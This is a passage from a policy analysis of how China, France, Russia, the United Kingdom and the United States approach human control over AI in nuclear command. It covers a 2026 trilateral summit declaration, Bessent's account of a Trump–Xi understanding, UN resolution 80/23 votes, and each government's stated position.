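Neither the four points nor the preamble mentions AI. The dialogue could still cover it, because "reducing nuclear risks" is a broad heading and the three Western states put human control under the same heading in 2022. China's reported offer of transparency could also fit there, but the wording does not require anyone to discuss AI or transparency.

At his press conference, Putin acknowledged that the document set no ambitious goals and said that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. Nobody can be forced to comply with any political declaration, but his remarks suggest that a sentence on AI in this one would have put little pressure on Russia.

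According to Expert's *Владимир Путин выступил на пресс-конференции по итогам трехстороннего саммита в Китае*, Putin said the leaders had discussed UN reform, security and non-proliferation, freedom of navigation, and the International Criminal Court. City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration* gives the Chinese account of Xi's remarks, in which he called for preventing nuclear war, upholding the NPT and setting up mechanisms to manage crises. Neither account mentions AI. Both are short summaries, so someone may have raised it, but there is no evidence that the three presidents discussed it together.

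It is also unclear when the three countries could return to the subject. Putin said they had not agreed to meet regularly in this format, while China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said they would keep coordinating at working level.

### Bessent's account of the Trump–Xi understanding

Trump and Xi did discuss AI when they met separately on the same day. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC what they had agreed. He used the Trump administration's name for AI, "SI", which stands for "super intelligence".

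He described the understanding in three ways with different meanings. A Reuters report in The Straits Times quotes him saying that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". Taken literally, this covers everything from using nuclear weapons to routing a supply truck. He then said that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", which leaves out minor ones. Later in the interview, he spoke of not launching a major military operation without human involvement, which might require only that a person approve the start.

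The broadest version is hard to reconcile with American plans, which the narrower versions would fit more easily. Frudd (2026) notes in *Bessent* that Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (formerly secretary of defense), announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Two Senate bills aimed at preserving human judgment in military systems have not passed.

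Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in any of the three. Launching one is a major military action, so the understanding would cover the decision to use nuclear weapons, as the Lima sentence does. It is weaker than the Lima sentence in one respect, because it asks for humans to be "involved" rather than in control. Both would let software detect and assess an attack unaided. Bessent also reported "very robust discussion" on containing the growth of nuclear weapons, but as a separate subject, according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

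China's account of the meeting is more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This is Xi's recommendation, not a recorded agreement between the two men, and it does not mention armed forces. Segye Ilbo's *APEC 계기 만난 트럼프·시진핑...대만·무역·AI 테이블에* adds that, in the Chinese account, Trump said the two countries could cooperate on AI.

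Trump's own descriptions are no closer to Bessent's. He told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", but gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He spoke to Fox News of "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Both phrases could refer to civilian AI alone. The White House did not respond when The Epoch Times asked for details of the agreement.

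Neither government is known to have published a text of the understanding. The Russian magazine Profile also treats it as an announced arrangement without a published, legally binding agreement. Its article *США и Китай договорились не допускать автономного применения ИИ в военных операциях* concludes that Beijing has publicly confirmed the principle of human control, but not necessarily the military limits that Bessent described.

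After the 2024 Lima meeting, by contrast, both governments published the sentence on human control over nuclear use. Their accounts matched more closely than China's press release alone would suggest, because a longer statement by the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson, published in People's Daily as *外交部发言人全面介绍中美元首利马会晤情况*, also says the two presidents stressed that they should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. China was willing to mention military AI in writing in 2024, which makes its absence from China's 2026 account more noticeable.

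Bessent spoke on the record and was in a position to know, since UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* lists him among the officials who accompanied Trump at the talks. But he was also presenting the understanding as one of the trip's main achievements, and he is a finance minister who was describing a military rule from memory. UDN lists neither country's defence chief among the officials at the talks.

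Washington also announced more than Beijing confirmed after the Beijing summit in May 2026. A White House fact sheet said that Trump and Xi had agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of denuclearising North Korea, but Davenport found neither point in the Chinese statements. At Shenzhen, Xi probably accepted some general principle of human control over AI, since the Chinese side published one. So far, only Bessent has reported the specific rule about military action, and China has not confirmed it.

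### The American and Chinese dialogue on AI

The Shenzhen understanding followed six months of announcements about a channel for discussing AI. During Trump's visit to Beijing on 14 and 15 May, the two presidents agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed, according to Global Times' *Chinese, US leaders agree to launch intergovernmental AI dialogue*. Bessent said at the time that the two countries would work out a protocol on best practices and try to keep the most advanced models away from non-state actors. The two governments had met only once through the earlier channel, in Geneva in May 2024, according to World Journal's *落實元首共識 中國外交部：將與美展開AI議題政府對話*.

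Xi's visit to Washington in September produced an agreement to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On 11 November, the day of the South China Morning Post article, Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide on Major* (2026) pointed to a further announcement by the Treasury secretary that the two countries were launching a new AI dialogue. It is unclear whether these were three steps towards one channel or partly separate arrangements.

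Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* gives the most specific description. Bessent had met Vice Premier He Lifeng to create a dialogue in which each government could notify the other of AI-related threats. This might help in a nuclear crisis, for example by letting one government quickly tell the other that it was not responsible for an AI-driven cyberattack on a warning network. But this use is hypothetical, and none of the dialogue's reported aims concerns nuclear command.

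The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026) reports that the two presidents also agreed at Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for what both governments call a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability". Davenport explains that China uses this phrase for the whole relationship, not just in the nuclear sense, and that it concerns politics and economics as much as the military balance. The action plan could therefore leave out nuclear weapons entirely.

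The channel could also close for reasons unrelated to AI. In July 2024 China broke off talks with the United States on reducing nuclear risks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. In May 2026 another arms package for Taiwan, reportedly worth $14 billion, was awaiting Trump's signature, and he described it as "a very good negotiating chip".

### Why the declaration has no AI clause

The accounts of the summit differ in what they cover as well as in how reliable they are.

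| Account | Kind of evidence | Concerns AI? | Concerns nuclear weapons? | Includes Russia? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South China Morning Post, 11 November | Unnamed sources before the summit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Declaration toward Peace, 19 November | Text published by all three governments | No | Yes | Yes |
| Xi's remark to Trump on AI, 19 November | China's own account | Yes | No | No |
| Bessent's interview, 20 November | One participant's oral account | Yes, in military use | Only by implication | No |

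Of the four accounts, only the one from the newspaper's unnamed sources connects AI, nuclear weapons and Russia. It is also the weakest evidence, and it describes talks that were still in progress.

In the published accounts of the summit, no official from any of the three governments explains why AI is missing from the declaration. Every explanation is therefore a guess, though some are better supported than others.

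Russian resistance is the most obvious explanation. The newspaper reported before the summit that Moscow was cautious, which fits Jake Sullivan's account of earlier Russian opposition to such language. Such resistance would also explain why AI came up between Trump and Xi but not, as far as anyone has reported, among the three. However, nobody has reported that Russia rejected a clause at Shenzhen, or that anyone formally proposed one.

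A Russian objection would also explain only part of what happened. Washington and Beijing did not need Putin's consent to repeat the Lima sentence in their own accounts of the bilateral meeting, yet neither account appears to include it. They may have thought it unnecessary to affirm the same thing twice, or one of them may no longer have wanted to affirm it.

Lack of time is another possibility. A source told the South China Morning Post that preparations were slow and that the leaders' crowded schedules might prevent a meeting. Officials were also still arguing about the format. Vedomosti's *Россия, США и Китай ведут переговоры по повестке насчет ИИ* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that China wanted each leader to read a prepared statement, while the Trump administration wanted a freer exchange. The delays are fairly well documented, but they would have hindered a new agreement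 more than a sentence that two of the three had already accepted. Officials also had time to agree on wording about refined petroleum.

Trump's priorities may have mattered too. He had said he wanted the meeting to be about denuclearisation, and afterwards he spoke of how hard it would be for a country with 4,000 nuclear weapons to give up half of them. He has described AI as a race between the United States and China, with no other country close, and he offered "joint guardrails" for the two countries. These remarks suggest he had little reason to bring AI to a meeting with Putin, although he has not given this as a reason.

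HK01's *深圳《和平宣言》* (2026) addresses a different omission, arguing that the drafters deliberately left out arms cuts and kept to risk reduction in order to respect China's smaller arsenal while answering American fears of miscalculation. That is a reasonable account of the nuclear paragraph, and Peskov's remark about China supports part of it. It does not explain the absence of AI, since a sentence on human control would not have required China to give up any weapons, and Xi had already affirmed the principle in Lima.

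## UN votes and treaty conference drafts

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so none of the five can block a text there the way each can in the P5 process or at an NPT review conference. On 1 December 2025 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, which demands human control. Four of the five had already endorsed that principle in some form, but none of the five voted for the resolution.

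An Assembly resolution of this kind has no legal force over a state's weapons, but it is useful evidence of governments' views because they had to take a position on text that others had written, and many gave reasons. They did so mainly in the First Committee, which handles disarmament and security. Every member state can vote on a draft there before the full Assembly votes.

### What resolution 80/23 asks for

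The UN General Assembly's resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has a preamble that gives its reasons, followed by four numbered operative paragraphs that contain the Assembly's requests and decisions.

In paragraph 1, the Assembly "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until all nuclear weapons are gone. This is broader than the Lima sentence, which covers only the decision to use the weapons. It is arguably also broader than the 2022 pledge, which applies to actions "critical" to informing and executing a decision, because paragraph 1 covers the systems as a whole. A government could not exempt warning software by calling its work non-critical. But the resolution does not define control or oversight, so it leaves open how closely an officer must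 check the software's output.

Paragraph 2 urges the nuclear-weapon states "that have not yet done so" to adopt and publish national policies that affirm human control, put it into practice, and establish that AI systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The Assembly also asks the states to report voluntarily to relevant forums on how they are carrying this out, without prejudice to their national security.

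The resolution mentions support for human control from each of the five except Russia, so the paragraph seems to affect Russia most. The other four would also have work to do, because the Lima sentence is not a published doctrine, and neither it nor the 2022 pledge explains how a government will put human control into practice.

According to paragraph 3, common understandings and confidence-building measures are urgently needed, and states should develop them in disarmament bodies and treaty meetings. Paragraph 4 puts the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026.

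The preamble's two main concerns are that AI could distort the information leaders rely on and shorten the time they have to act, and that its technical flaws, such as vulnerability to hacking and "hallucinations", could lead to accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The Assembly then takes note of the Lima sentence, which it places in the context of military AI, and urges "other similar explicit declarations".

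The resolution also notes that France and Britain have affirmed the 2022 wording as their long-standing policy. The United States made the same pledge with them, but the resolution cites only the narrower US statement with China.

Mexico wrote the draft and began consultations in July 2025. It submitted the text with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. All six have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Ten more states later sponsored the draft, including Brazil, Indonesia and Ireland. Introducing it on 30 October, Mexico's representative stressed that it would cost nothing and create no new process, according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

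Mexico had also softened the text to win support. Switzerland praised the changes for making it more focused and balanced. Egypt regretted them, saying that Mexico had given up much of the draft's ambition on disarmament and that the nuclear-weapon states had "still elected to turn their back" (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025).

### How the five voted

The First Committee approved the draft, then called L.56, on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations roll call shows France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voting against, along with Argentina, Burundi, Israel and North Korea. China abstained, as did India and Pakistan.

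A month later, the full Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The Central African Republic had joined the opponents, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). China was not among the nine, and Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained again.

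Allies of the United States and Russia did not vote with them. All 29 NATO members without nuclear weapons of their own abstained in the committee, as did Japan and South Korea, and Australia voted in favour. Kazakhstan, a military ally of Russia, was one of the sponsors, and Belarus abstained.

The committee also voted separately on two paragraphs of L.56. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*, a record kept by a group that campaigns for disarmament, lists the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Russia as having requested votes on L.56. The committee approved the preamble's paragraph about AI's technical flaws by 94 to 8, with 47 abstentions. It approved paragraph 4, which only puts the subject on the next agenda, by 101 to 7, with 43 abstentions.

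Governments did not vote separately on paragraph 1, so none has a recorded vote on the demand for human control alone.

The table shows how the five voted in the First Committee in 2025. Its last column covers a more general resolution on military AI.

| State | L.56 on nuclear command, as a whole | L.56, paragraph 4 (next year's agenda) | L.46 on military AI, as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Abstained | Abstained | In favour |
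| France | Against | Against | In favour |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against |
| United Kingdom | Against | Against | In favour |
| United States | Against | Against | Against |

### Objections to the wording

France explained the vote for all three Western states and gave only one criticism, that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI applications (*Explanation of vote*, 2025). The three then restated their 2022 pledge almost word for word, which shows that they still stood by it in October 2025, after changes of government in London and Washington.

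The criticism has some basis. The benefits mentioned in the preamble are mostly for disarmament, where AI might help verify that a state has given up its weapons. The preamble does not mention earlier missile detection or better protection of command networks, the uses that interest militaries most.

India made the same objection more bluntly, saying that AI could improve nuclear command systems and that states should not stigmatise a whole technology. Japan also cited the need to balance risks and opportunities, and both countries abstained. Australia and Switzerland agreed that the text could have said more about AI's possible benefits, but voted for it.

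Even supporters of the resolution criticized its paragraph on technical flaws. Switzerland abstained on the paragraph because it seemed to conflate the dangers of AI with those of all digital systems, such as malfunctions and intrusions. The Swiss representative added that the wording might overstate the risk by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. South Korea voted against the paragraph but abstained on the whole resolution.

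Russia objected to the lack of definitions. The day before the vote, its representative told the committee that states had no shared understanding of AI or human control. He said any commitment made without one would be speculative and open to different interpretations, and he urged other delegations to join Russia in voting against the draft.

This is a real weakness, and other states noticed it. India abstained partly because states lacked a common understanding of the concepts. Switzerland said the text ignored what is specific to human control over nuclear weapons. But the 2022 and 2024 statements have the same gap, and the other four nuclear-weapon states made them anyway. Paragraph 3 of the resolution also calls for the common understandings that Russia said were missing. Russia's argument was about the order of work. It wanted agreed definitions before any political commitment, while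 Mexico wanted the commitment to start the work on definitions.

### Objections to the forum

Russia also disputed that the General Assembly was the right place for the subject. Its representative said that separating AI from the rest of strategic stability was counterproductive. He called the matter extremely sensitive and said that discussions should take place primarily among nuclear-armed states.

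Taken at face value, this is an argument for raising AI in the P5 process, or in a larger group that includes the other four nuclear-armed states. It does not rule out a Russian commitment to human control, but it makes one harder to reach, because talks on AI would have to wait for a wider discussion of nuclear forces that the five have not managed to begin.

France, Britain and the United States did not criticise the forum in their joint explanation, but they voted against paragraph 4, which only schedules another discussion. This suggests that they shared some of Russia's reluctance. Their complaint about balance may explain part of their opposition, because the title of the agenda item names AI's risks and not its benefits. But Japan, Canada and Belgium voted for the paragraph, even though Japan had made much the same complaint. All three abstained on the resolution as a whole, which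 let them keep the subject on the agenda without endorsing Mexico's text.

Part of the United States' reason may be general impatience with the committee. On 3 November, its representative said that a shortage of "conferences, working groups, or joint statements" was not holding back disarmament. He blamed China and Russia for failing to engage in meaningful arms control. He also asked the sponsors of nuclear resolutions to propose them every two or three years, so that states would not repeat the same contentious votes annually.

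Supporters of the resolution accepted part of the argument about the forum. Australia said the nuclear-weapon states were integral to any future discussion and encouraged Mexico to keep working with them. Its representative still valued the resolution as a "demand signal", a way for other countries to show the five what they expect. A nuclear war would affect those countries too, so they have an interest in how the five command their weapons even though they cannot take part in the decisions.

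### The disarmament framing

The resolution ties human control to disarmament. Its first three operative paragraphs all contain the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", and the preamble describes measures to reduce risk as no substitute for disarmament. This wording lets the sponsors avoid suggesting that nuclear weapons are acceptable as long as people control them. Zimbabwe made the same point, explaining that its vote in favour was not a licence for any use or threat of use.

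There is little direct evidence that this language decided the five states' votes on L.56, though they might be expected to dislike it. In their joint explanation, the three Western states rejected several other resolutions because of their descriptions of disarmament or their references to the treaty banning nuclear weapons. They discussed L.56 in a separate paragraph, where they raised neither objection. L.56 does not mention the ban treaty, and the three began their statement by affirming the ultimate goal of a world without nuclear weapons.

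Russia did not criticise the disarmament language either when it explained its vote on L.56. The framing may still have mattered to all four governments as part of a long-running dispute with the sponsors, but none of them gave it as a reason for opposing this text.

### Why states opposed a principle they had pledged

The three Western states' complaint about the resolution's balance explains why they did not support it better than it explains why they voted against it. Japan and India made much the same complaint but abstained. The three probably voted no because of what the resolution would have called on them to do.

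The three states wrote their 2022 pledge themselves and included no review. Under resolution 80/23, other states would set the terms, ask for published doctrines and reports on how each government was applying them, and return to the subject a year later. The three may sincerely support human control but refuse to let the General Assembly supervise their promise. The vote against paragraph 4 is the best evidence for this interpretation, although none of them has confirmed it.

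Loyalty to the United States is a weaker explanation for the French and British votes. The three countries coordinate closely on nuclear matters, as their joint statement shows, but France and Britain do not always vote with Washington. A few days after they voted with it on L.56, both voted for the general resolution on military AI that Washington opposed. Britain also supported the nuclear test-ban treaty resolution, which only the United States voted against.

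China's position is harder to interpret. Reaching Critical Will lists it among the states that explained their votes on L.56. A day before the vote, a Chinese representative had criticised a different resolution, sponsored by Japan, for trying to impose uniform standards of nuclear transparency. China held that such measures should be voluntary and reflect differences in arsenal size and security conditions.

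Paragraph 2 of Mexico's resolution, which calls for doctrines to be published, could have raised the same concern. But that paragraph describes reporting as voluntary, and China also abstained on the two paragraphs that do not deal with transparency. By abstaining, China avoided opposing a text that quotes its own statement with approval, but also avoided endorsing the text's requests.

### The votes on AI in the military domain

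The Netherlands and South Korea proposed the general resolution on military AI, and the Assembly considered versions of it in 2024 and 2025. The resolution covers the opportunities and dangers of military AI without singling out nuclear command.

In 2024, the First Committee approved a draft resolution on artificial intelligence in the military domain by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. Only Russia and North Korea voted against it, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The draft asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them.

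The committee approved the 2025 version by 163 to 5, and the full Assembly adopted it by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions each time. The United States, which had supported the 2024 text, voted against it with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi. Since the 2024 vote, the text had gone beyond collecting opinions to convening informal discussions among states in Geneva in 2026, and Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president.

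The American delegation objected to where such discussions might lead. In its explanation, it warned of a "global governance regime" that would place a critical technology and American forces under centralised control, and said that trying to determine AI's future at the UN would be "a gross violation of national sovereignty". *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) quotes the explanation at length.

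This was a strong reaction to three days of informal talks. But the United States also voted differently across the committee's whole agenda. Bjertén and Varella note that the country forced votes on resolutions that had recently passed without one, including a text on preventing an arms race in outer space. It was also the only state to vote against a resolution on the report of the UN's Disarmament Commission. The change on military AI is therefore as much evidence of a new American attitude to the UN as of a new view of AI.

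In *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, Klare (2025) sees the American vote on nuclear command as consistent with this outlook and with Trump's talk of a race for dominance in AI. That is plausible, because paragraph 3 of resolution 80/23 also refers to possible further international measures. But it is an inference, since the American delegation objected to global governance when explaining its vote on the general resolution, and on nuclear command it relied on its joint statement with France and Britain.

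Russia was more consistent in its opposition, voting against the general text in both years. In 2025 it also argued that Mexico's resolution prejudged the outcome of international discussions on military AI, but it voted against the text that would arrange such discussions in Geneva. Russia may prefer a forum that works by consensus, where it could block an outcome it disliked.

China voted for the general resolution on military AI in 2025. In the full Assembly, it abstained on a resolution about lethal autonomous weapons, as it had on the one about nuclear command. On these three texts, China supported broad discussion of military AI but abstained on resolutions about a particular kind of weapon or system.

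### The Assembly's 2026 session

Resolution 80/23 put the subject on the First Committee's agenda for autumn 2026 but did not require anyone to propose another resolution. It is unclear whether the committee voted on one that October or November.

In October, during the same session, the First Committee approved Japan's annual resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons by 150 votes to 7, with 25 abstentions. The five nuclear-weapon states were divided on it. China and Russia voted against, and the United States and France abstained, as Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports.

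In November, Russia won approval for its own AI resolution in the Second Committee, which deals with economic matters. The vote was 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). The sponsors, who included Belarus and North Korea, called for wider access to AI in developing countries and opposed letting a few companies and states monopolise it. They expressly excluded military uses from the resolution. Western states objected to the parts on sharing technology.

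Russia is therefore willing to have the UN set principles for AI if Russia writes the text and the text excludes its armed forces. American opposition is broader. In the Security Council in September, the American representative rejected global governance of AI altogether, while China's representative called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety. A UN text on nuclear command has to overcome both Russia's objection to the military subject and the United States' objection to global rules.

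### The AI passage at the 2026 NPT conference

Agreement on AI was harder to reach at the NPT review conference, held from 27 April to 22 May 2026, because the conference works by consensus. Earlier drafts of its outcome document included a passage on AI, which some delegations wanted to strengthen, but the last draft omitted it. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported that only Russia had opposed the passage.

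Russia's behaviour at the General Assembly makes the first half of that account credible. In October 2025 it argued mainly that states had no agreed definitions and that nuclear powers should discuss the subject primarily among themselves. Both arguments apply just as well to a text negotiated by the NPT's 191 parties. Russia's reported caution before the Shenzhen summit later in 2026 also supports this part of the account.

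The state that objected may not have been alone in opposing the passage. France, Britain and the United States had voted against a UN text on the same subject six months earlier. Better wording might have met their complaint about AI's benefits, and a passage that merely repeated their own pledge would have been easy for them to accept. But a consensus conference does not vote on each paragraph, so no roll call shows which states supported or opposed the passage. Once one state has objected, others that dislike a passage can stay silent and avoid the blame.

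Even without the passage, the document failed over other disputes, mainly the one on Iran, so its failure does not show that AI was too divisive for the NPT. But if Rauf is right, AI could have become too divisive if the passage had stayed in, because Russia would have had to either drop its objection or block the whole document.

### The call by the ban treaty's parties

The parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons can agree much more easily because none of them has nuclear weapons. At their first review conference, on 4 December 2026, they called for human control and warned of the dangers of bringing AI and other new technologies into nuclear command, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026).

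The request made at the ban treaty's conference follows one of the suggestions in resolution 80/23, which asked states to take up the subject in meetings of treaty parties. It is even more limited than the resolution because none of the governments that would have to carry it out attended the conference, whereas the five at least had to vote at the General Assembly and could explain their positions.

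The call could be useful to the five, even if it is uncomfortable. The ban treaty's parties regard nuclear weapons as unacceptable under anyone's control, but they were willing to ask for human control in the meantime. A joint P5 statement on human control would therefore answer a request from many of the five's strongest critics, although those critics would say it did not go far enough.

### How far a vote reveals a government's view

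A state votes on a whole text, so its vote may not reflect its view of the principle in the title. In 2025, China told the First Committee that it favoured the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons, but it voted against Japan's abolition resolution. Its objections included being grouped with Russia and the United States as one of the three states with the largest arsenals. The United States said that it supported the resolution's central approach but abstained, citing, among other reasons, paragraphs on gender and development goals.

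India's vote on L.56 is also a poor guide to its position on human control. Its representative stated that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons, but India still abstained. Belarus abstained too, and may have had entirely different reasons. A vote in favour can be just as hard to interpret. Iran supported the resolution and said that states must never delegate nuclear decisions to autonomous systems, but it had no nuclear arsenal to which the demand would apply.

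Votes are better evidence of what governments will accept from others. France, Britain and the United States voted against L.56, which shows that they would not accept this text or an annual debate about it. Their votes cannot mean that they had abandoned human control, because they repeated their pledge to it the same day. Russia's vote is weaker evidence of its view of human control, because it had never joined a statement on the principle with any of the other four. Its representative objected to the timing, the forum and the lack of definitions, but did not argue that a machine should be allowed to decide on nuclear use.

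## What each of the five governments says

Shortly before the NPT review conference of April 2026, Russia stated in writing that humans remain decisively involved in controlling its nuclear weapons. The other four governments had already made similar statements, so all five have now endorsed some version of human control, though Russia has done so only unilaterally. They still disagree about who should discuss the subject, in which forum, and which other disputes they would have to settle first.

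The main sources for these positions are laws, doctrine papers, officials' speeches and the national reports that the 2010 NPT conference asked the five to submit. Britain, France and Russia filed reports for the 2026 conference. China and the United States had not yet filed theirs shortly before it opened, according to *Messages from Moscow* in the newsletter strategicsimplicity (2026).

### The United States

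The Trump administration has restated the American rule at least once, in October 2025, when the United States, Britain and France repeated their 2022 pledge in a joint explanation of vote at the UN.

Congress has also written part of the rule into law. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, an annual defence law that President Biden signed in December 2024, makes it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. It also protects the checks that show whether an order is genuine. The provision covers less than the 2022 pledge because it does not mention the warning and advice that reach the president. It also sets no penalty. But it is harder to undo, because only Congress can repeal a statute, while a new administration can replace a nuclear posture review by itself.

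American plans for AI in nuclear command look modest for now, judging by Scharre and Depp's interview with War on the Rocks. This makes it less likely that Washington is cautious about joint texts because it wants to protect a large programme already under way, although outside analysts might not know about a secret one.

Washington's main condition for nuclear talks is that China takes part. Flatoff and Kimball report that Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw devoted most of the American opening statement at the 2026 conference to China's nuclear build-up and to an allegation that China had carried out a prohibited test in 2020. Yeaw said the United States had proposed multilateral talks because all five states have duties under Article VI. Sahil Shah, writing for the European Leadership Network, thinks this position in practice puts off formal limits with Russia indefinitely.

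The Trump administration objects to international rules on AI in general, as it showed at the Security Council in September 2026. According to CNews, Trump told the UN that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else and meant to stay there. Klare (2026) reports that the United States had also stayed away from the informal UN exchange on military AI in Geneva in June.

This objection would apply to some of the more ambitious ideas for a P5 framework, such as the Future of Life Institute's proposal for an intergovernmental agency that would recommend standards for AI in nuclear command and might later grow into an organisation for global governance. It is not an objection to human control over nuclear weapons, and it would not apply to a short statement that the five wrote themselves, which would create no global body and give no outsider authority over American technology.

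### The United Kingdom and France

Britain has made its own pledge as well as the joint one. In its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022, the government promised to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. The pledge does not rule out using AI in those systems.

The UK government's *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20 and 21* (2025) says that only the prime minister can authorise the use of British nuclear weapons, which the government presents as a guarantee of political control. The paragraphs on deterrence do not mention AI, but they say that British submarines on patrol are at several days' notice to fire, which the government says lengthens the time available for decisions. A government with days to act has less need of software that analyses an attack in seconds. However, the notice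 period describes normal patrols, and a government could presumably shorten it in a crisis.

Britain promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that comply with the NPT, but reserves the right to review that promise if emerging technologies pose a threat comparable to weapons of mass destruction. The government does not specify which technologies. Britain could therefore keep a human in charge of every decision to use nuclear weapons and still widen the circumstances in which it might use them.

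The UK government published the final version of its *UK National Report for the 11th Review Conference* in February 2026. On the publication page, it reaffirms the commitments of the 2000 and 2010 conferences and says it hopes for a consensus on stronger transparency and accountability.

Under France's defence code, the president gives the order to use nuclear weapons and the chief of the defence staff has it carried out. Reaching Critical Will's *National reports submitted to the 2025 NPT Preparatory Committee* records that France submitted its national report for 2022 to 2026 a year early. France's commitment on AI is the 2022 pledge. Like Britain and the United States, it also endorsed the text of the 2024 Seoul summit on military AI, which applied the principle of human control to nuclear command.

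France has become less open about its forces in other ways. It recently decided to stop publishing even a ceiling for the size of its arsenal, according to strategicsimplicity. President Macron has also announced a policy of "forward deterrence", under which, according to the Russian government, France may deploy parts of its nuclear forces on allies' territory. Neither decision contradicts the pledge on human control, but France is unlikely to volunteer much about its command software while it is withholding more about its warheads.

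Britain and France have long been reluctant to discuss their forces outside the P5 process, mainly because their arsenals are small compared with those of the United States and Russia. The European Council on Foreign Relations adds that China's projected force will also far exceed theirs, even after the increases they have announced. Europeans also have reason to worry about talks that others lead, because Washington might make concessions on Ukraine in return for Russian agreement on arms control.

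The British government's draft report also says that the P5 meetings are no substitute for high-level bilateral dialogue and are not a place to negotiate binding risk-reduction measures. Since Britain is also reluctant to use other forums, there is little prospect of a negotiated agreement on AI that would cover British forces. Its position still allows for a political statement, which is all that most advocates of a P5 text on AI expect at first.

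### China

China's stated rule is that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima in 2024. China has not published an explanation of how it applies this rule or any plans for AI in its nuclear command. It is also the least open of the five about its forces in general. When strategicsimplicity surveyed the documents, China had published neither a national report for the 2026 NPT review conference nor figures for its arsenal.

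China set out its wider position in a 2025 white paper on arms control. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations, China acknowledged an interest in reducing nuclear risks and proposed that the other four states adopt its policy of no first use, a pledge never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. Critics call the proposal unenforceable and possibly counterproductive. It also conflicts with British doctrine, under which the government is deliberately vague about when, how and on what scale it might use its nuclear weapons.

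No first use and human control are separate promises, and a state can keep either while breaking the other. A president who personally orders a first strike keeps human control but breaks a no-first-use pledge, while a machine that retaliates by itself after a nuclear attack breaks only the promise of human control. But if software wrongly reports incoming missiles and a government retaliates, that government has struck first without meaning to. A state that takes its no-first-use pledge seriously therefore has a strong reason to make people check its warnings. China could use this argument to support a text broader than the Lima sentence, which does not cover warning.

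China has not strictly required a no-first-use pledge before discussing human control. It accepted the Lima sentence without such a pledge from the United States. Its no-first-use proposal matters more for the five as a group, because China raises it when others ask for risk reduction in general. If AI came up as part of risk reduction in the P5 process, China would probably raise no first use again, and the other four would probably decline again.

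Chinese officials also argue that the countries with the largest arsenals have "special and primary responsibilities" to reduce them before China joins any negotiations. This argument is about the number of weapons and has no obvious bearing on whether an officer checks a computer's warning, since a small arsenal under poor control could start a war as easily as a large one. But China has reason to be wary of any format that treats its forces as comparable to American ones, whatever the subject.

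China also has a concern about AI that human control would not address. Much of its deterrent is missiles on mobile launchers, which are safe only while an enemy cannot find them. The Future of Life Institute warns that AI could help surveillance systems find such launchers, which might lead a state to use its weapons earlier in a crisis. An American promise to keep humans in charge of American launches would not protect Chinese launchers from American sensors. This may be one reason China sees limited value in widening the pledge, although Chinese officials have not said so.

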